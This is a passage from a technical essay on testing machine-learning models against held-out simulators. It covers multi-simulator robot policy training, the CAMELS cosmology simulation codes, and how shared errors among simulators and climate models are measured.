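These drops are far larger than chance would produce. The result also depends heavily on which simulator is held out. The IsaacSim policy's result was 60% in Genesis but 3.6% in MuJoCo. Policies transferred poorly between IsaacGym and IsaacSim in both directions, even though NVIDIA makes both.

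The policy trained in all three simulators succeeded in 56.4% of attempts in MuJoCo. Lei and colleagues emphasise that this was 52.8 percentage points higher than the policy trained only in IsaacSim, the worst of the three. It was only 6.4 points higher than the policy trained only in IsaacGym, the best. The reported rates fit ten attempts at each motion, or 140 in all. With that many attempts, the success rates of two equally good policies would differ by no more than about 10 points in 90% of comparisons, and retraining from another seed would add further variation. The MuJoCo results therefore give little evidence that training in all three simulators is better than training in the best one, although it helps a developer a good deal if they don't know which one is best.

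Other results are stronger. A policy trained in IsaacSim and Genesis together succeeded in 40% of attempts in IsaacGym, compared with 14.3% and 4.3% for policies trained in only one of the two. On one motion, policies trained in a single simulator with randomized parameters succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo, while a policy trained in IsaacSim, IsaacGym and Genesis succeeded every time. But a policy trained in just IsaacSim and IsaacGym also succeeded in only 10% of attempts on this motion, so the improvement appeared when Genesis was added.

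Training in the simulators one after another worked less well. It raised success in unfamiliar simulators by at most 5% and lowered it in IsaacGym and MuJoCo. Lei and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which later training overwrites what the network learned earlier.

Finally, the team tested policies on a physical G1 after training them in several simulators, this time with randomized parameters. They report that every policy worked without further training, but they give no success rates and no comparison with policies trained in one simulator. Seo and colleagues had also moved policies to a physical G1 after training in a single simulator with randomization, though for walking rather than these motions. The robot trial therefore doesn't show that the extra simulators were needed.

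### The mixture theorem and its assumption

Lei and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They define a simulator's sim-to-real gap as the largest absolute difference, over a whole class of policies, between the score a policy earns in the simulator and the score it earns in reality. They then bound this gap by a constant times Δ. For simulator *i*, Δ*ᵢ* is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, taken at the situation and action where that distance is greatest. Their mixed simulator draws each next state from simulator *i* with probability *wᵢ*:

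$$T_Q(\cdot \mid s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, T_i(\cdot \mid s,a), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The theorem states that the mixture's gap is no larger than that of the best single simulator. The proof depends on an assumption, which is that reality lies closer to some mixture than to any one simulator:

$$\min_w \Delta_Q < \min_i \Delta_i$$

A one-dimensional case shows how this can fail. Let friction stand for the whole of the physics, with a true value of 0.5 and three simulators at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The distance of a mixture from the truth is

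$$0.1\,w_1 + 0.2\,w_2 + 0.3\,w_3$$

The smallest possible error is 0.1, reached only by giving the first simulator all the weight. Equal weights double the error to 0.2. Because the simulators share a bias, no mixture is more accurate than the best single simulator. Their spread, from 0.6 to 0.8, gives no warning of this bias because it excludes the true value.

Having simulators that err on both sides of the truth is not enough to satisfy the assumption, although it seems to be the favourable case. If the true value is 0.5 and the simulators use 0.4 and 0.6, their average is correct, but the mixture in the theorem uses one of the two values at each step instead of the average. It is therefore always wrong by 0.1, and by the proof's measure it is no closer to the truth than either simulator. Overestimates and underestimates may cancel in a policy's final score, but the proof does not rely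 on that.

The assumption can hold when simulators are wrong in different situations. Suppose one simulator is off by 0.1 on wet floors and exact on dry ones, and the other is the reverse. Δ is the error in the worst situation, so it is 0.1 for each. An equal mixture is off by 0.05 on both floors, which halves the worst error. The theorem does not show whether real physics engines have such complementary errors, which is an empirical question.

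Even where the assumption holds, a developer can't easily use the theorem. The proof uses the weights that bring the mixture closest to reality, and finding them requires knowing the real physics. It also assumes that some policy reaches the upper bound, but policies that never enter the situations where the simulators are wrong don't reach it. The gap measures how accurately a simulator predicts scores, not how well a policy trained in it performs. For example, training at frictions of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 might still produce a cautious gait that works at 0.5. The held-out tests are therefore better evidence for PolySim than the theorem.

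### Policies that recognise where they are

A policy trained in several simulators could learn a different behaviour for each one, although the case for such training assumes that it will settle on behaviour that works in all of them. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this split in policies trained on a mixture of simulated and real data. The policies used camera images to push a T-shaped object across a table to a marked position. They learned by imitating real demonstrations by a human operator and simulated ones by a planning program.

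With 50 real demonstrations alone, the robot succeeded in 10 of 20 trials. Adding simulated demonstrations raised this to 19 for the best policy. With only 10 real demonstrations, adding simulated ones raised the number of successful trials from 2 to 14.

Wei and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a policy's internal activity whether its input was a simulated or a real scene. At the image-encoding layer, the probes were always right, which is unsurprising because the images look different. At the final layer, just before the policy outputs an action, they were still right 74–93% of the time. The information persisted through all the intermediate processing, which suggests that it was useful for choosing actions.

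To find out why, the team replaced reality with a second simulator so they could control each difference separately. The first simulator used simplified physics that ignores momentum, and the second used fuller physics. The success rate fell when the researchers made the images from the two look the same, and it recovered when they added a label identifying the simulator. But when the two simulators had the same physics, removing the visual difference improved performance. The policies benefited from telling the simulators apart only when the physics required different actions.

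Recognising the setting helped in this experiment because the training data included correct behaviour for the target setting. A policy trained only in simulators has no such behaviour to select for the real world. If it has learned one gait for IsaacGym and another for Genesis, it may use either on a real floor, or a blend that it never practised. Even without cameras, a policy could infer the simulator from the way its feet slip. In PolySim, the policy trained in all three simulators succeeded in 92.9% of attempts in IsaacGym and 100% in IsaacSim, but only 56.4% in MuJoCo, where it had not been trained. The lower rate could reflect this kind of specialisation, or MuJoCo could be harder. Lei and colleagues report no policy trained in MuJoCo, which would distinguish the two explanations.

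The results of the driving studies are similarly ambiguous, because their networks had trained on images from all three simulators. When a network fails in Udacity and succeeds in BeamNG, the cause may be the physics or behaviour it learned specifically for Udacity's images. A developer could distinguish these causes by keeping one simulator's physics and changing only its images to look like the other's. If the steering changes while the road and the car's position stay the same, the network is responding to the simulator's appearance.

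## Cosmology networks tested on unfamiliar simulations

Cosmologists can run a cleaner test on a held-out simulator than engineers working on robots or self-driving cars can, because they know the correct answer exactly for every simulated universe. They train neural networks on universes from one program and test them on universes from another.

### The CAMELS project

The simulated universes come from CAMELS (Cosmology and Astrophysics with MachinE Learning Simulations), a project that produces training data for networks that estimate properties of the universe. The two most important properties here are the matter density and the clumpiness of matter. The matter density, Ω_m, is the share of the universe's energy that is matter. The clumpiness, σ₈, measures how much the density of matter varies between regions of a standard size.

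Astronomers already know both numbers to within a few per cent from patterns on the largest scales. Smaller scales contain more information, but exploding stars and black holes push gas around there. Cosmologists call this effect feedback, and they disagree about how to model it. A simulation can't resolve single stars, so each program estimates their effects with formulas, much as climate models do for clouds. The three main CAMELS codes, IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and ASTRID, use different formulas and different methods for calculating gas flow. ("Code" here means a program together with its formulas.)

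For each code, the project ran 1,000 simulations of a cube about 120 million light years across. The runs varied in matter density (0.1 to 0.5), clumpiness (0.6 to 1.0) and four feedback parameters, and each began from a different random starting state. Varying the runs within each code resembles domain randomization, but the differences between codes are structural. In *Learning the Universe with the 2nd Generation of CAMELS*, Genel, Jo and colleagues (2026) explain that the project began with two codes because a robust method should work with either.

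Researchers set the matter density before running a simulation, so they can measure a network's error as the difference between its estimate and the true value. They can also train a network on the second code to check whether the first network does poorly there only because the task is harder.

Most of these networks give an estimate *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* that states how uncertain the estimate is. Researchers measure accuracy by the root-mean-square error, a kind of average in which large errors count more. To check the stated uncertainties, they divide each error by the standard deviation that the network gave for it, square the result and average over all *N* simulations:

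$$\chi^2 = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_N^2}{N}, \qquad z_i = \frac{\mu_i - t_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where *tᵢ* is the true value in simulation *i*. The result is about 1 if the errors are as large as the network's stated uncertainties imply, and 25 if they are typically five times larger. For comparison, always answering 0.3 for the matter density would give a root-mean-square error of about 0.115, because the true values are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5. Always answering 0.8 for clumpiness would give the same error.

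### Failures on a second and a third code

In 2022, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained networks to estimate the matter density from the properties of a single galaxy, such as the mass of its stars. The estimates were precise to about 10%, but networks trained on IllustrisTNG galaxies gave wrong answers for SIMBA galaxies, and vice versa. Echeverri, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, reproduced this failure and extended the test to two more codes, ASTRID and Magneticum. No network worked reliably on galaxies from all the other codes.

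A minority of galaxies accounted for most of the poor performance on unfamiliar simulations. For the network trained on ASTRID, the error was more than about 2.6 times the stated uncertainty for 11% of IllustrisTNG galaxies, 26% of SIMBA galaxies and 30% of Magneticum galaxies. For ASTRID's own galaxies, the share was under 1%, which is about what accurate uncertainties would produce. The galaxies with the largest errors in the other simulations tended to have properties at the edge of the training data or outside it. When Echeverri and colleagues removed the galaxies with large errors, the networks transferred much better. But they needed the correct answers to find those galaxies, and removing the largest errors improves any network's score.

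A network that works on a second code can still fail on a third. In *The CAMELS project*, Ni, Genel and colleagues (2023) tested an existing network that estimated matter density and clumpiness from maps of all the matter in a slice of the simulation. It had been trained on IllustrisTNG and worked equally well on SIMBA. On ASTRID, which was new at the time, it still estimated the density correctly but got the clumpiness wrong, and it made a similar error on Magneticum.

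The ASTRID maps looked more like the IllustrisTNG maps than the SIMBA maps did, so visual similarity was a poor guide to which simulations the network would work on. Ni and colleagues suspect that the network relied on complex details, possibly numerical artefacts, shared by IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. If so, comparing those two codes could not have revealed the problem.

### Training on two codes

Training a network on both codes might make it ignore the peculiarities of each. Ni and colleagues tried this with maps of gas temperature, a harder case because a network trained on either IllustrisTNG or SIMBA alone failed on the other. The network trained on both codes worked on both, and it did better on ASTRID than either single-code network. But it still did much worse on ASTRID than on the codes it had trained on, especially for clumpiness.

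The improvement is relevant to the worry that a policy trained in several simulators may learn a separate behaviour for each. If the network had only sorted maps into IllustrisTNG-like and SIMBA-like ones and treated each kind separately, it should have done no better on ASTRID than the networks trained on one code. Ni and colleagues therefore think the combined training taught it some features common to both codes.

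Echeverri and colleagues found no such benefit with single galaxies. Their networks worked on the two codes used in training but failed on the third. The team suggests that training on several codes may never make a network robust, given how few codes exist. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from so few codes, particularly since the temperature maps showed a partial gain. But neither experiment produced a network that could be trusted on a third code.

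### The ASTRID-trained network that transferred

*Robust field-level likelihood-free inference with galaxies* (de Santi, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that did transfer widely. It represented each simulated universe as a graph, with galaxies as points and lines connecting neighbouring galaxies. The network received the distances and angles between galaxies, each galaxy's velocity along the line of sight, and the total number of galaxies. The team used it to estimate only the matter density, because its estimates of clumpiness were poor even on the code it had trained on.

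The team trained networks on different codes and tested each on the others. They also tried adding the mass of each galaxy's stars to the inputs:

| Training code and inputs | Error on own code | Errors on other simulation sets | Highest χ² on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRID, positions and velocities | 0.043 | 0.015–0.047 | 2.4 |
| IllustrisTNG or SIMBA, positions and velocities | 0.030–0.031 | 0.018–0.190 | 682 |
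| ASTRID, with stellar mass added | 0.039 | 0.032–0.077 | 14 |

The scores in the first row leave out one ASTRID and four Magneticum predictions with very large errors, but the contrast is still clear. The ASTRID-trained network had the largest error on its own code but transferred best to the others. Adding stellar mass made it more accurate on ASTRID and less accurate on most other codes. A developer who chose between these networks by their scores on the training simulator would have picked one that transferred less well.

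De Santi and colleagues attribute the success mainly to the variety of the ASTRID simulations, which each contain between about 30 and 5,000 galaxies, a much wider range than in IllustrisTNG or SIMBA. The properties of ASTRID's galaxies also vary more. A test on Magneticum supports this explanation. Its simulations contain 3,655 galaxies on average, compared with 737 in IllustrisTNG, and the networks trained on IllustrisTNG and SIMBA did worst on Magneticum. When the team reduced the galaxy counts by leaving out the smaller Magneticum galaxies, those networks improved significantly.

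The team also trained a network on IllustrisTNG simulations that varied 28 parameters instead of six, but the network did poorly on the other codes. Even with the extra parameters, the number of galaxies varied less in these simulations than in ASTRID. For domain randomization, this suggests that the variety of situations a simulator produces matters more than the number of settings a developer varies.

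The team also suggests that the network learned a physical relation between galaxies' positions and velocities that doesn't depend on how galaxies form. Networks given only positions or only velocities did poorly, which fits this idea. But the IllustrisTNG and SIMBA networks received both inputs and still failed, so the inputs alone don't explain the result. Training on ASTRID doesn't always solve the problem either, since Echeverri and colleagues' single-galaxy network was also trained on it.

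A later network that worked on unfamiliar simulations was also trained on simulations with many galaxies. In *Galaxy Phase-Space and Field-Level Cosmology*, de Santi, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2025) trained a network on L-Galaxies, a kind of model that needs less computation because it adds galaxies by formula to a simulation of dark matter alone. The network estimated the matter density to about 10% and transferred to three other models of that kind and to four full simulation codes, including IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and ASTRID. The L-Galaxies simulations contained 5,233 galaxies on average, more than the simulations from any code used for testing.

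### The CAMELS-CROCODILE test

In *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (September 2026) tested a graph network on simulations from CROCODILE, a new code with substantially different feedback. Genel and colleagues had trained the network to estimate matter density and clumpiness using 1,024 IllustrisTNG simulations, which varied 35 parameters in cubes with eight times the original volume. CROCODILE sets the strength of supernova feedback from detailed simulations of the gas bubbles that supernovae blow, rather than from the properties of whole galaxies. With default settings, feedback weakens the clustering of matter on small scales by up to 27% in IllustrisTNG, compared with a few per cent in CROCODILE.

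Nagamine and colleagues applied the network, without retraining or adjusting it, to 201 CROCODILE simulations that varied 26 parameters. They also had to count galaxies the same way in both codes. The original team had counted any object with at least 20 star particles, the units in which the program tracks stars. In CROCODILE the mass of a star particle varies fourfold between runs, so the same rule would have selected different galaxies in each. Nagamine's team used a minimum stellar mass instead. In a check on the first 128 runs, a lower minimum changed the errors by at most 5%.

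The table gives the results for all 201 simulations, and for the 155 that contain no more galaxies than the largest training example:

| Measure | IllustrisTNG test set | All 201 CROCODILE runs | 155 runs within the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter density, error | 0.035 | 0.132 | 0.053 |
| Matter density, χ² | not given | 30 | 4.6 |
| Clumpiness, error | 0.093 | 0.124 | 0.107 |
| Clumpiness, χ² | not given | 25 | 22 |

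Across all 201 runs, the network did no better than giving the same middle value every time. The error for the matter density was nearly four times as large as on IllustrisTNG. The error for clumpiness grew by only a third, but the network was already weak at estimating it, so it had less accuracy to lose. In several runs with a true matter density between about 0.35 and 0.5, the network estimated 0.07 to 0.12, and in one case it gave a negative density, which is impossible.

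The stated uncertainties did not grow with the errors. A χ² of 30 means the errors were typically more than five times the stated uncertainties. These averages exclude three extreme runs for each quantity, and including them raises χ² to 56 for the matter density and 265 for clumpiness.

No training example has more than 24,396 galaxies, and removing the 46 test simulations that exceed this number eliminates essentially all the extreme failures. The error for the matter density falls to 1.5 times its value on IllustrisTNG, although the uncertainties are still too small. The error for clumpiness falls only slightly, and the overconfidence hardly changes.

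### Unfamiliar inputs and different physics

A network can fail on a new simulator because the inputs fall outside its training range, or because familiar inputs have different correct answers. For input *x* and correct answer *θ*, the first is a change in *p*(*x*), the probability of each input, and the second is a change in *p*(*θ* | *x*), the probability of each answer given the input.

Most of the failure on matter density appears to be of the first kind. In a controlled experiment that helps explain it, Nagamine and colleagues varied one technical setting, the number of star particles that each gas particle can produce, and kept the matter density at 0.3, the clumpiness at 0.8 and the starting state the same. As the number of galaxies rose from 5,100 to 9,200, the network's estimate of matter density fell from 0.34 to 0.31 and its estimate of clumpiness rose from 0.74 to 0.89. These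 galaxy counts are all within the training range, but the largest CROCODILE simulations contain about 80,000 galaxies, over three times the training maximum. If the density estimate keeps falling as the count rises that far, this could produce the absurdly low density estimates.

The 46 excluded runs tended to have weak supernova feedback, high matter density and high clumpiness. Weak feedback was also associated with underestimates of the matter density, but this association disappeared once the team controlled for the number of galaxies. Different physics still played a part by helping to produce the unfamiliar inputs. But a developer can count the galaxies without knowing the correct answer, and so could have declined to use the network on those 46 simulations.

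The same check would not have caught the errors in clumpiness. Nagamine and colleagues suggest that the network estimates clumpiness partly from the number of galaxies, which feedback in CROCODILE also changes a great deal. Simulations with the same number of galaxies can then differ in clumpiness, which would be a failure of the second kind. The evidence is incomplete, because a simulation with a familiar number of galaxies may still be unfamiliar in another way, such as how the galaxies cluster.

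For some tasks, networks transfer well between simulation codes. Thakkar and Shah (2026), in *Scaling and Cross-Simulation Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for Cosmic-Web Classification*, trained networks to classify the structure around each galaxy as an empty void, a flat sheet, a filament or a dense knot. They tested every pairing of training and test code among IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and ASTRID on 300 new simulations. They measured performance by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the four classes. Changing the training code lowered their best network's score by at most about 0.025, from a typical value of 0.65. On IllustrisTNG galaxies, the network trained on SIMBA did slightly better than the one trained on IllustrisTNG.

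The number of galaxies mattered here too, but the trouble came from having too few. The lowest scores, around 0.2, came from simulations with fewer than about a hundred galaxies. One possible reason for the good transfer is that the correct class depends only on the distribution of dark matter, which gravity largely determines and the codes treat similarly. Thakkar and Shah did not test this explanation, but their result shows that simulators can differ without harming every system trained in them.

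### Inaccuracy and unwarranted confidence

An inaccurate network does little harm if its error bars are correct. A network that always predicted a matter density of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.115, would have a χ² of about 1, so its predictions would be uninformative but not misleading.

The clumpiness results for the 155 simulations within the training range show the opposite problem. The error was only 1.15 times its value on IllustrisTNG, so a developer who compared errors alone would have noticed little wrong. But a χ² of 22 means the errors were typically between four and five times the stated uncertainty. Someone using these estimates would confidently rule out the true value. Nagamine and colleagues consider this more dangerous than plain inaccuracy, because the network's output doesn't reveal the problem, and for real galaxies there is no known correct answer to check against.

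A held-out simulator test therefore has to measure the uncertainties as well as the score. I infer from the cosmology results that the same would apply to a robot policy that hands control to a person when its estimated chance of success is low. If that estimate stays high in an unfamiliar simulator while the robot falls over, both the policy and the safeguard have failed.

### Why one held-out simulator is weak evidence

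Nagamine and colleagues also ran 27 CROCODILE simulations with the default settings, changing only the random starting state. The network was nearly right on these, overestimating the matter density by 0.013 and clumpiness by 0.028 on average, with χ² values of 1.1 and 1.4. A team that tested only the default settings would have concluded that the network transferred well. Tests on a held-out simulator therefore need to vary its parameters as widely as the training simulations did.

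The choice of simulator can also reverse the result. When de Santi and colleagues added stellar mass to their network's inputs, some of its scores improved on Magneticum, but it did worse on the other codes. They point out that with only ASTRID and Magneticum, they would have wrongly concluded that the change helped.

Simple probability shows how little one success establishes. Suppose that a network passes on a fraction *p* of all possible codes, and that each test uses a code drawn at random. The chance of passing *n* tests in a row is *pⁿ*. The values of *p* that make such a run at least 5% likely are

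$$p \ge 0.05^{1/n}$$

After one pass, *p* could be as low as 5%. The ASTRID-trained network succeeded on four other codes, and after four passes *p* could still be as low as 47%.

Even this is generous, because the codes are not random draws. Several share ancestry, and modellers tuned them to similar observations. De Santi and colleagues also singled out the ASTRID-trained network after seeing which network did best on the other codes, so those codes no longer provide a fully independent test. CROCODILE could provide one, but Nagamine and colleagues tested only the network trained on IllustrisTNG on it.

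Passing tests on several codes also doesn't protect a network against a simplification that all the codes share. Every CAMELS cube has exactly the average density of its whole universe, whereas a real region of the same size may be denser or emptier. De Santi and colleagues tested the effect of this by cutting 100 cubes out of a much larger IllustrisTNG simulation. They first retrained their ASTRID network to handle cubes with ordinary edges, because in the standard simulations a galaxy near one face counts as a neighbour of those near the opposite face. On 35 of the 100 cubes, the error was still more than 3.7 times the stated uncertainty. The original network had passed on standard IllustrisTNG cubes, so the errors more likely came from the way the new cubes were made than from unfamiliar galaxy physics. Real surveys also observe pieces of a larger universe.

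## Why simulators share errors and how dependence is measured

Comparing simulators cannot reveal a simplification that all of them share, such as the fixed average density of the CAMELS cubes.

### Shared bias and spread

Write the answer of simulator *i* as the truth *T*, plus a shared bias *b*, plus the simulator's own error *eᵢ*:

$$x_i = T + b + e_i$$

Suppose a real box slides 10 centimetres when a robot pushes it. Three simulators share a bias of 3 centimetres, and their own errors are −1, 0 and 1. They predict 12, 13 and 14. The standard deviation of these answers is 1 centimetre, but their average is wrong by 3. Subtracting one answer from another shows why the spread is so misleading:

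$$x_i - x_j = e_i - e_j$$

The bias cancels. The spread would still be 1 centimetre if the bias were zero, or 30.

More simulators don't help much. If the own errors are independent, average zero and have standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the average of *N* simulators is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

With *b* = 3 and σ = 1, the typical error of the average is 3.06 centimetres for three simulators and 3.00 for a hundred.

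A shared bias can also produce what looks like a robust signal. Suppose a longer stride makes no difference to a real robot, but all ten simulators overstate its benefit by five percentage points. If this bias exceeds the noise, all ten show a significant improvement, and the result counts as robust under the IPCC's rule.

The shared bias can differ between situations, and the algebra applies to each one separately. Robot simulators might share an error on wet floors and none on dry ones. Similarly, climate models share an error in the recent warming of the tropical Pacific, but we can infer little from it about their errors elsewhere.

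### The effective number of simulators

A developer rarely knows the shared bias in a given situation, but may know how large such biases tend to be. Treat *b* as varying randomly from one situation to another, with mean zero and variance τ². The errors of any two simulators then have the correlation

$$r = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

because both contain the same *b*. Write *s*² for the variance of one simulator's whole error, τ² + σ². The average of *N* simulators combines *N* variances of *s*² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *rs*², all divided by *N*², so the variance of its error is

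$$\frac{s^2}{N}\,\big[1 + (N-1)\,r\big]$$

The average of *N*_eff fully independent simulators would have an error variance of *s*²/*N*_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of simulators:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

Ten simulators with an error correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. However many simulators the developer adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*:

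| Error correlation *r* | 5 simulators | 10 simulators | 100 simulators | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Correlation also shrinks the spread among simulators, reducing its expected variance to *s*²(1 − *r*). The usual standard error, the spread divided by √*N*, is therefore too small, both because the spread is smaller and because dividing by √*N* assumes independent errors. For ten simulators at *r* = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.22*s*, but the average is typically wrong by 0.74*s*.

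If some pairs of simulators are more alike than others, the formula still works with the average correlation over all pairs, as long as the simulators' errors are about equally large. For example, if five of ten simulators are copies of one program and the other five are independent, the average correlation is 0.22 and the effective number is 3.3. This is lower than the number of different programs, which is six, because the copied program is counted five times. Deleting four of the copies would raise the effective number to six.

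Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, made such an estimate for 24 models from CMIP3, an earlier phase of CMIP. They mapped each model's errors in 35 quantities, including air temperature, cloudiness and rainfall, by comparing its 1979–1999 averages with observations at every point on a grid. The models' error maps looked alike. For rainfall from December to February, the models' correlations with the average error map ranged from 0.52 to 0.81.

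Their effective number comes from the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations between the models' error maps:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The effective number of models equals 1 if all the error maps are identical and 24 if they are all uncorrelated. For the 24 models, it was three to four. Pennell and Reichler then subtracted from each map the part that resembled the average error map, and the effective number rose to 7.5, or 9 by another method. The estimate of three to four is the relevant one for judging how wrong the models could be together. The higher figures measure the variety left after removing the most obvious shared error.

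These numbers are not directly comparable with *N*_eff. If every pair of models had the same correlation *r*, the eigenvalue formula would reduce to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*²), which is larger than *N*_eff because *r* is squared. An eigenvalue count of three to four for 24 models corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which gives an *N*_eff of about 2. The conversion is rough because the real correlations varied between pairs and between quantities, but it suggests that averaging the 24 models reduced the error about as much as averaging two independent ones would.

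Shared code explains only a little of this. Pennell and Reichler found nine pairs of models whose remaining errors were significantly correlated, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. Yet dropping six of these models raised the effective number of models by less than 10%. Pennell and Reichler point to similar resolutions, numerical methods and parameterisations to explain why the other models were alike. Their estimate concerns the average climate of the recent past, and models that share errors there may not share them in their projections.

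### Two readings of an ensemble

Under one common interpretation of an ensemble, the errors of good simulators built entirely separately should have a correlation of 0.5, so a correlation of that size is not by itself evidence of a defect.

Most people start with an interpretation called truth-plus-error, in which the simulators' answers scatter around the truth, each with its own independent error. The correlation between errors is then zero, and the average approaches the truth as the ensemble grows. Abramowitz and colleagues say that researchers have often assumed this without stating it. They also cite evidence against it from the CMIP3 models, whose average did not appear to converge on the observations as the number of models increased.

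The alternative is the statistically indistinguishable reading, in which the truth is one more draw from the distribution that produced the simulators' answers. Let that distribution have variance σ². The error of each simulator is *xᵢ* − *T*, which has variance 2σ² because both terms vary. Any two errors contain the same *T*, so their covariance is σ², and the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = 0.5$$

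Ten such simulators are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, even if no team copied another's code. Averaging a very large number of them reduces the typical error by only 29%, from √2σ to σ.

The indistinguishable reading also allows for a shared bias *b*, which is the distance from the centre of the distribution to the truth. But it implies that this distance is usually about as large as the spread, so the spread is a fair guide to how far the truth may lie from the centre, although the standard error is not. Under the truth-plus-error reading, a developer with ten similar answers can locate the truth to within about a third of the spread. Under the indistinguishable reading, the uncertainty is slightly larger than the spread.

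Abramowitz and colleagues find two quite different justifications in the literature for treating the truth as random. The first is that the observed weather is a single outcome of a chaotic system, so even a perfect model would not match it. The second is that scientists are uncertain how best to represent the climate, and the spread reflects that uncertainty. Abramowitz and colleagues complain that one influential paper proposing the indistinguishable reading never made clear what its spread meant.

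Suppose a robot developer measures *r* by pushing a real box once in each of many situations, running each simulator once, and correlating the simulators' errors. If the box slides a little differently each time, two perfect simulators will show a correlation of 0.5, because the developer has compared both with the same noisy push. Averaging many real pushes in each situation removes this effect, so any remaining correlation is better evidence of a shared bias.

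### Rank histograms

Where real measurements exist, a rank histogram can test whether the truth is statistically indistinguishable from the simulators' answers. For each situation, the developer sorts the answers and notes where the truth falls among them. With three simulators, there are four possible places: below all the answers, in either of the two gaps, or above them all. If the truth behaves like another draw from the same distribution as the answers, each place is equally likely. The truth would then fall below all three answers a quarter of the time, so a single case, such as a true value of 10 with answers of 12, 13 and 14, proves little.

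The truth can fall below all three simulators' answers, above one, above two, or above all three. Over 40 unrelated situations, the indistinguishable reading predicts about ten cases in each of these four positions. Under the truth-plus-error reading, if each simulator is independently as likely to be too high as too low, the truth falls below all three answers in one case out of eight, and the expected counts are 5, 15, 15 and 5.

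The shape of the histogram suggests what is wrong with an ensemble. A peak at one end indicates that the members share a bias in one direction. Peaks at both ends suggest that the ensemble's spread is too small, and a peak in the middle suggests that it is too large.

Abramowitz and colleagues warn, however, that biases confined to particular regions can look like a lack of spread in the histogram. For example, all three simulators might overestimate sliding on wet floors and underestimate it on dry ones. The true value would then fall below every estimate on wet floors and above every estimate on dry floors, so a histogram that pools the two would have peaks at both ends. The developer might respond by widening the spread, which would flatten the histogram but leave both biases in place. Separate histograms for wet and dry floors would reveal them. A flat histogram is necessary but not sufficient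 for trusting the spread, and it covers only the kinds of situation that someone has measured.

### Tracing ancestry through code

A developer without measurements can still look for reasons to expect shared errors, starting with common code. Climate models consist of large components for the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice, which modelling groups can swap. *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments* (Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti, 2017) includes a table of the components of 38 models from CMIP5, the phase before CMIP6. The Norwegian model NorESM1-M has its own ocean component but shares its atmosphere and land components, CAM4 and CLM4, with the American model CCSM4, which a user could not tell from the models' names.

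Boé (2018), in *Interdependency in Multimodel Climate Projections*, studied whether sharing components affects climate models' results. According to Abramowitz and colleagues, Boé counted the components each pair of models shared and found that even one identical component brought their results measurably closer, both globally and regionally. No type of component mattered more than the others.

In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) traced the descent of 167 models, concentrating on the atmosphere. Few models have public source code, so they relied on publications, metadata and modelling centres' websites. Three families supplied about 70% of the model configurations in CMIP6, up from 52% for the three largest in CMIP5. Kuma and colleagues attribute the families' size partly to access to code. The code of the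 largest family, which descends from an American model called CCM, is public, and many European centres have a licence for the code behind the next largest. A family can therefore grow even if its models are not especially accurate.

Dependence among models affects headline results. In *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread*, Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues grouped the CMIP6 models into families, mainly by their output, and gave each family equal weight. This lowered the median climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, by 0.43°C.

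But ancestry predicts similarity better in some model families than in others. Kuma and colleagues found that the six CMIP6 models descended from the British model HadAM clustered closely in how clouds and other processes amplify or dampen warming, and all six had above-average climate sensitivity. The 17 descendants of CCM varied widely. The number of families is also partly a matter of judgement. Kuma and colleagues counted 14 in their 2022 draft, after splitting one very large family whose branches had separated in the 1980s, but identified 12 main families in the published version (Kuma et al., 2023).

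Abramowitz and colleagues raise several objections to measuring dependence by ancestry. It is often unclear what a model contains or whether two components are the same. Boé treated components as identical if their version numbers differed only in the minor number, but modelling centres don't number versions consistently. A family tree also doesn't show how to correct for the relationships in it, except by leaving models out. Some sharing is also harmless, such as when two models both use the standard equations of fluid flow, which are well established. Sharing matters when it involves parts that observations constrain poorly, such as cloud formulas.

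### Comparing outputs

Another approach compares models' output instead of their code. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, used control runs to group climate models by how their simulated temperature or rainfall varied over space and time. In the resulting tree, models from the same institution were close together, as were models that shared an atmospheric component and successive versions of one model. Output therefore contains signs of shared ancestry, which people can look for without access to the code.

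Models' outputs don't contain enough information to reconstruct their ancestry fully. Kuma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers built many water-flow models from interchangeable parts, so they knew exactly which models shared which parts. Clustering the models by output recovered these relationships poorly.

Abramowitz and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which is that accurate models should resemble one another. Suppose two physics engines with no common code predict that a box slides 30.1 and 29.9 centimetres, a third predicts 45, and the real distance is 30. The two accurate engines look like near-duplicates if judged only by their outputs, while the third looks independent. A developer who gave similar simulators less weight would therefore discount the two accurate ones.

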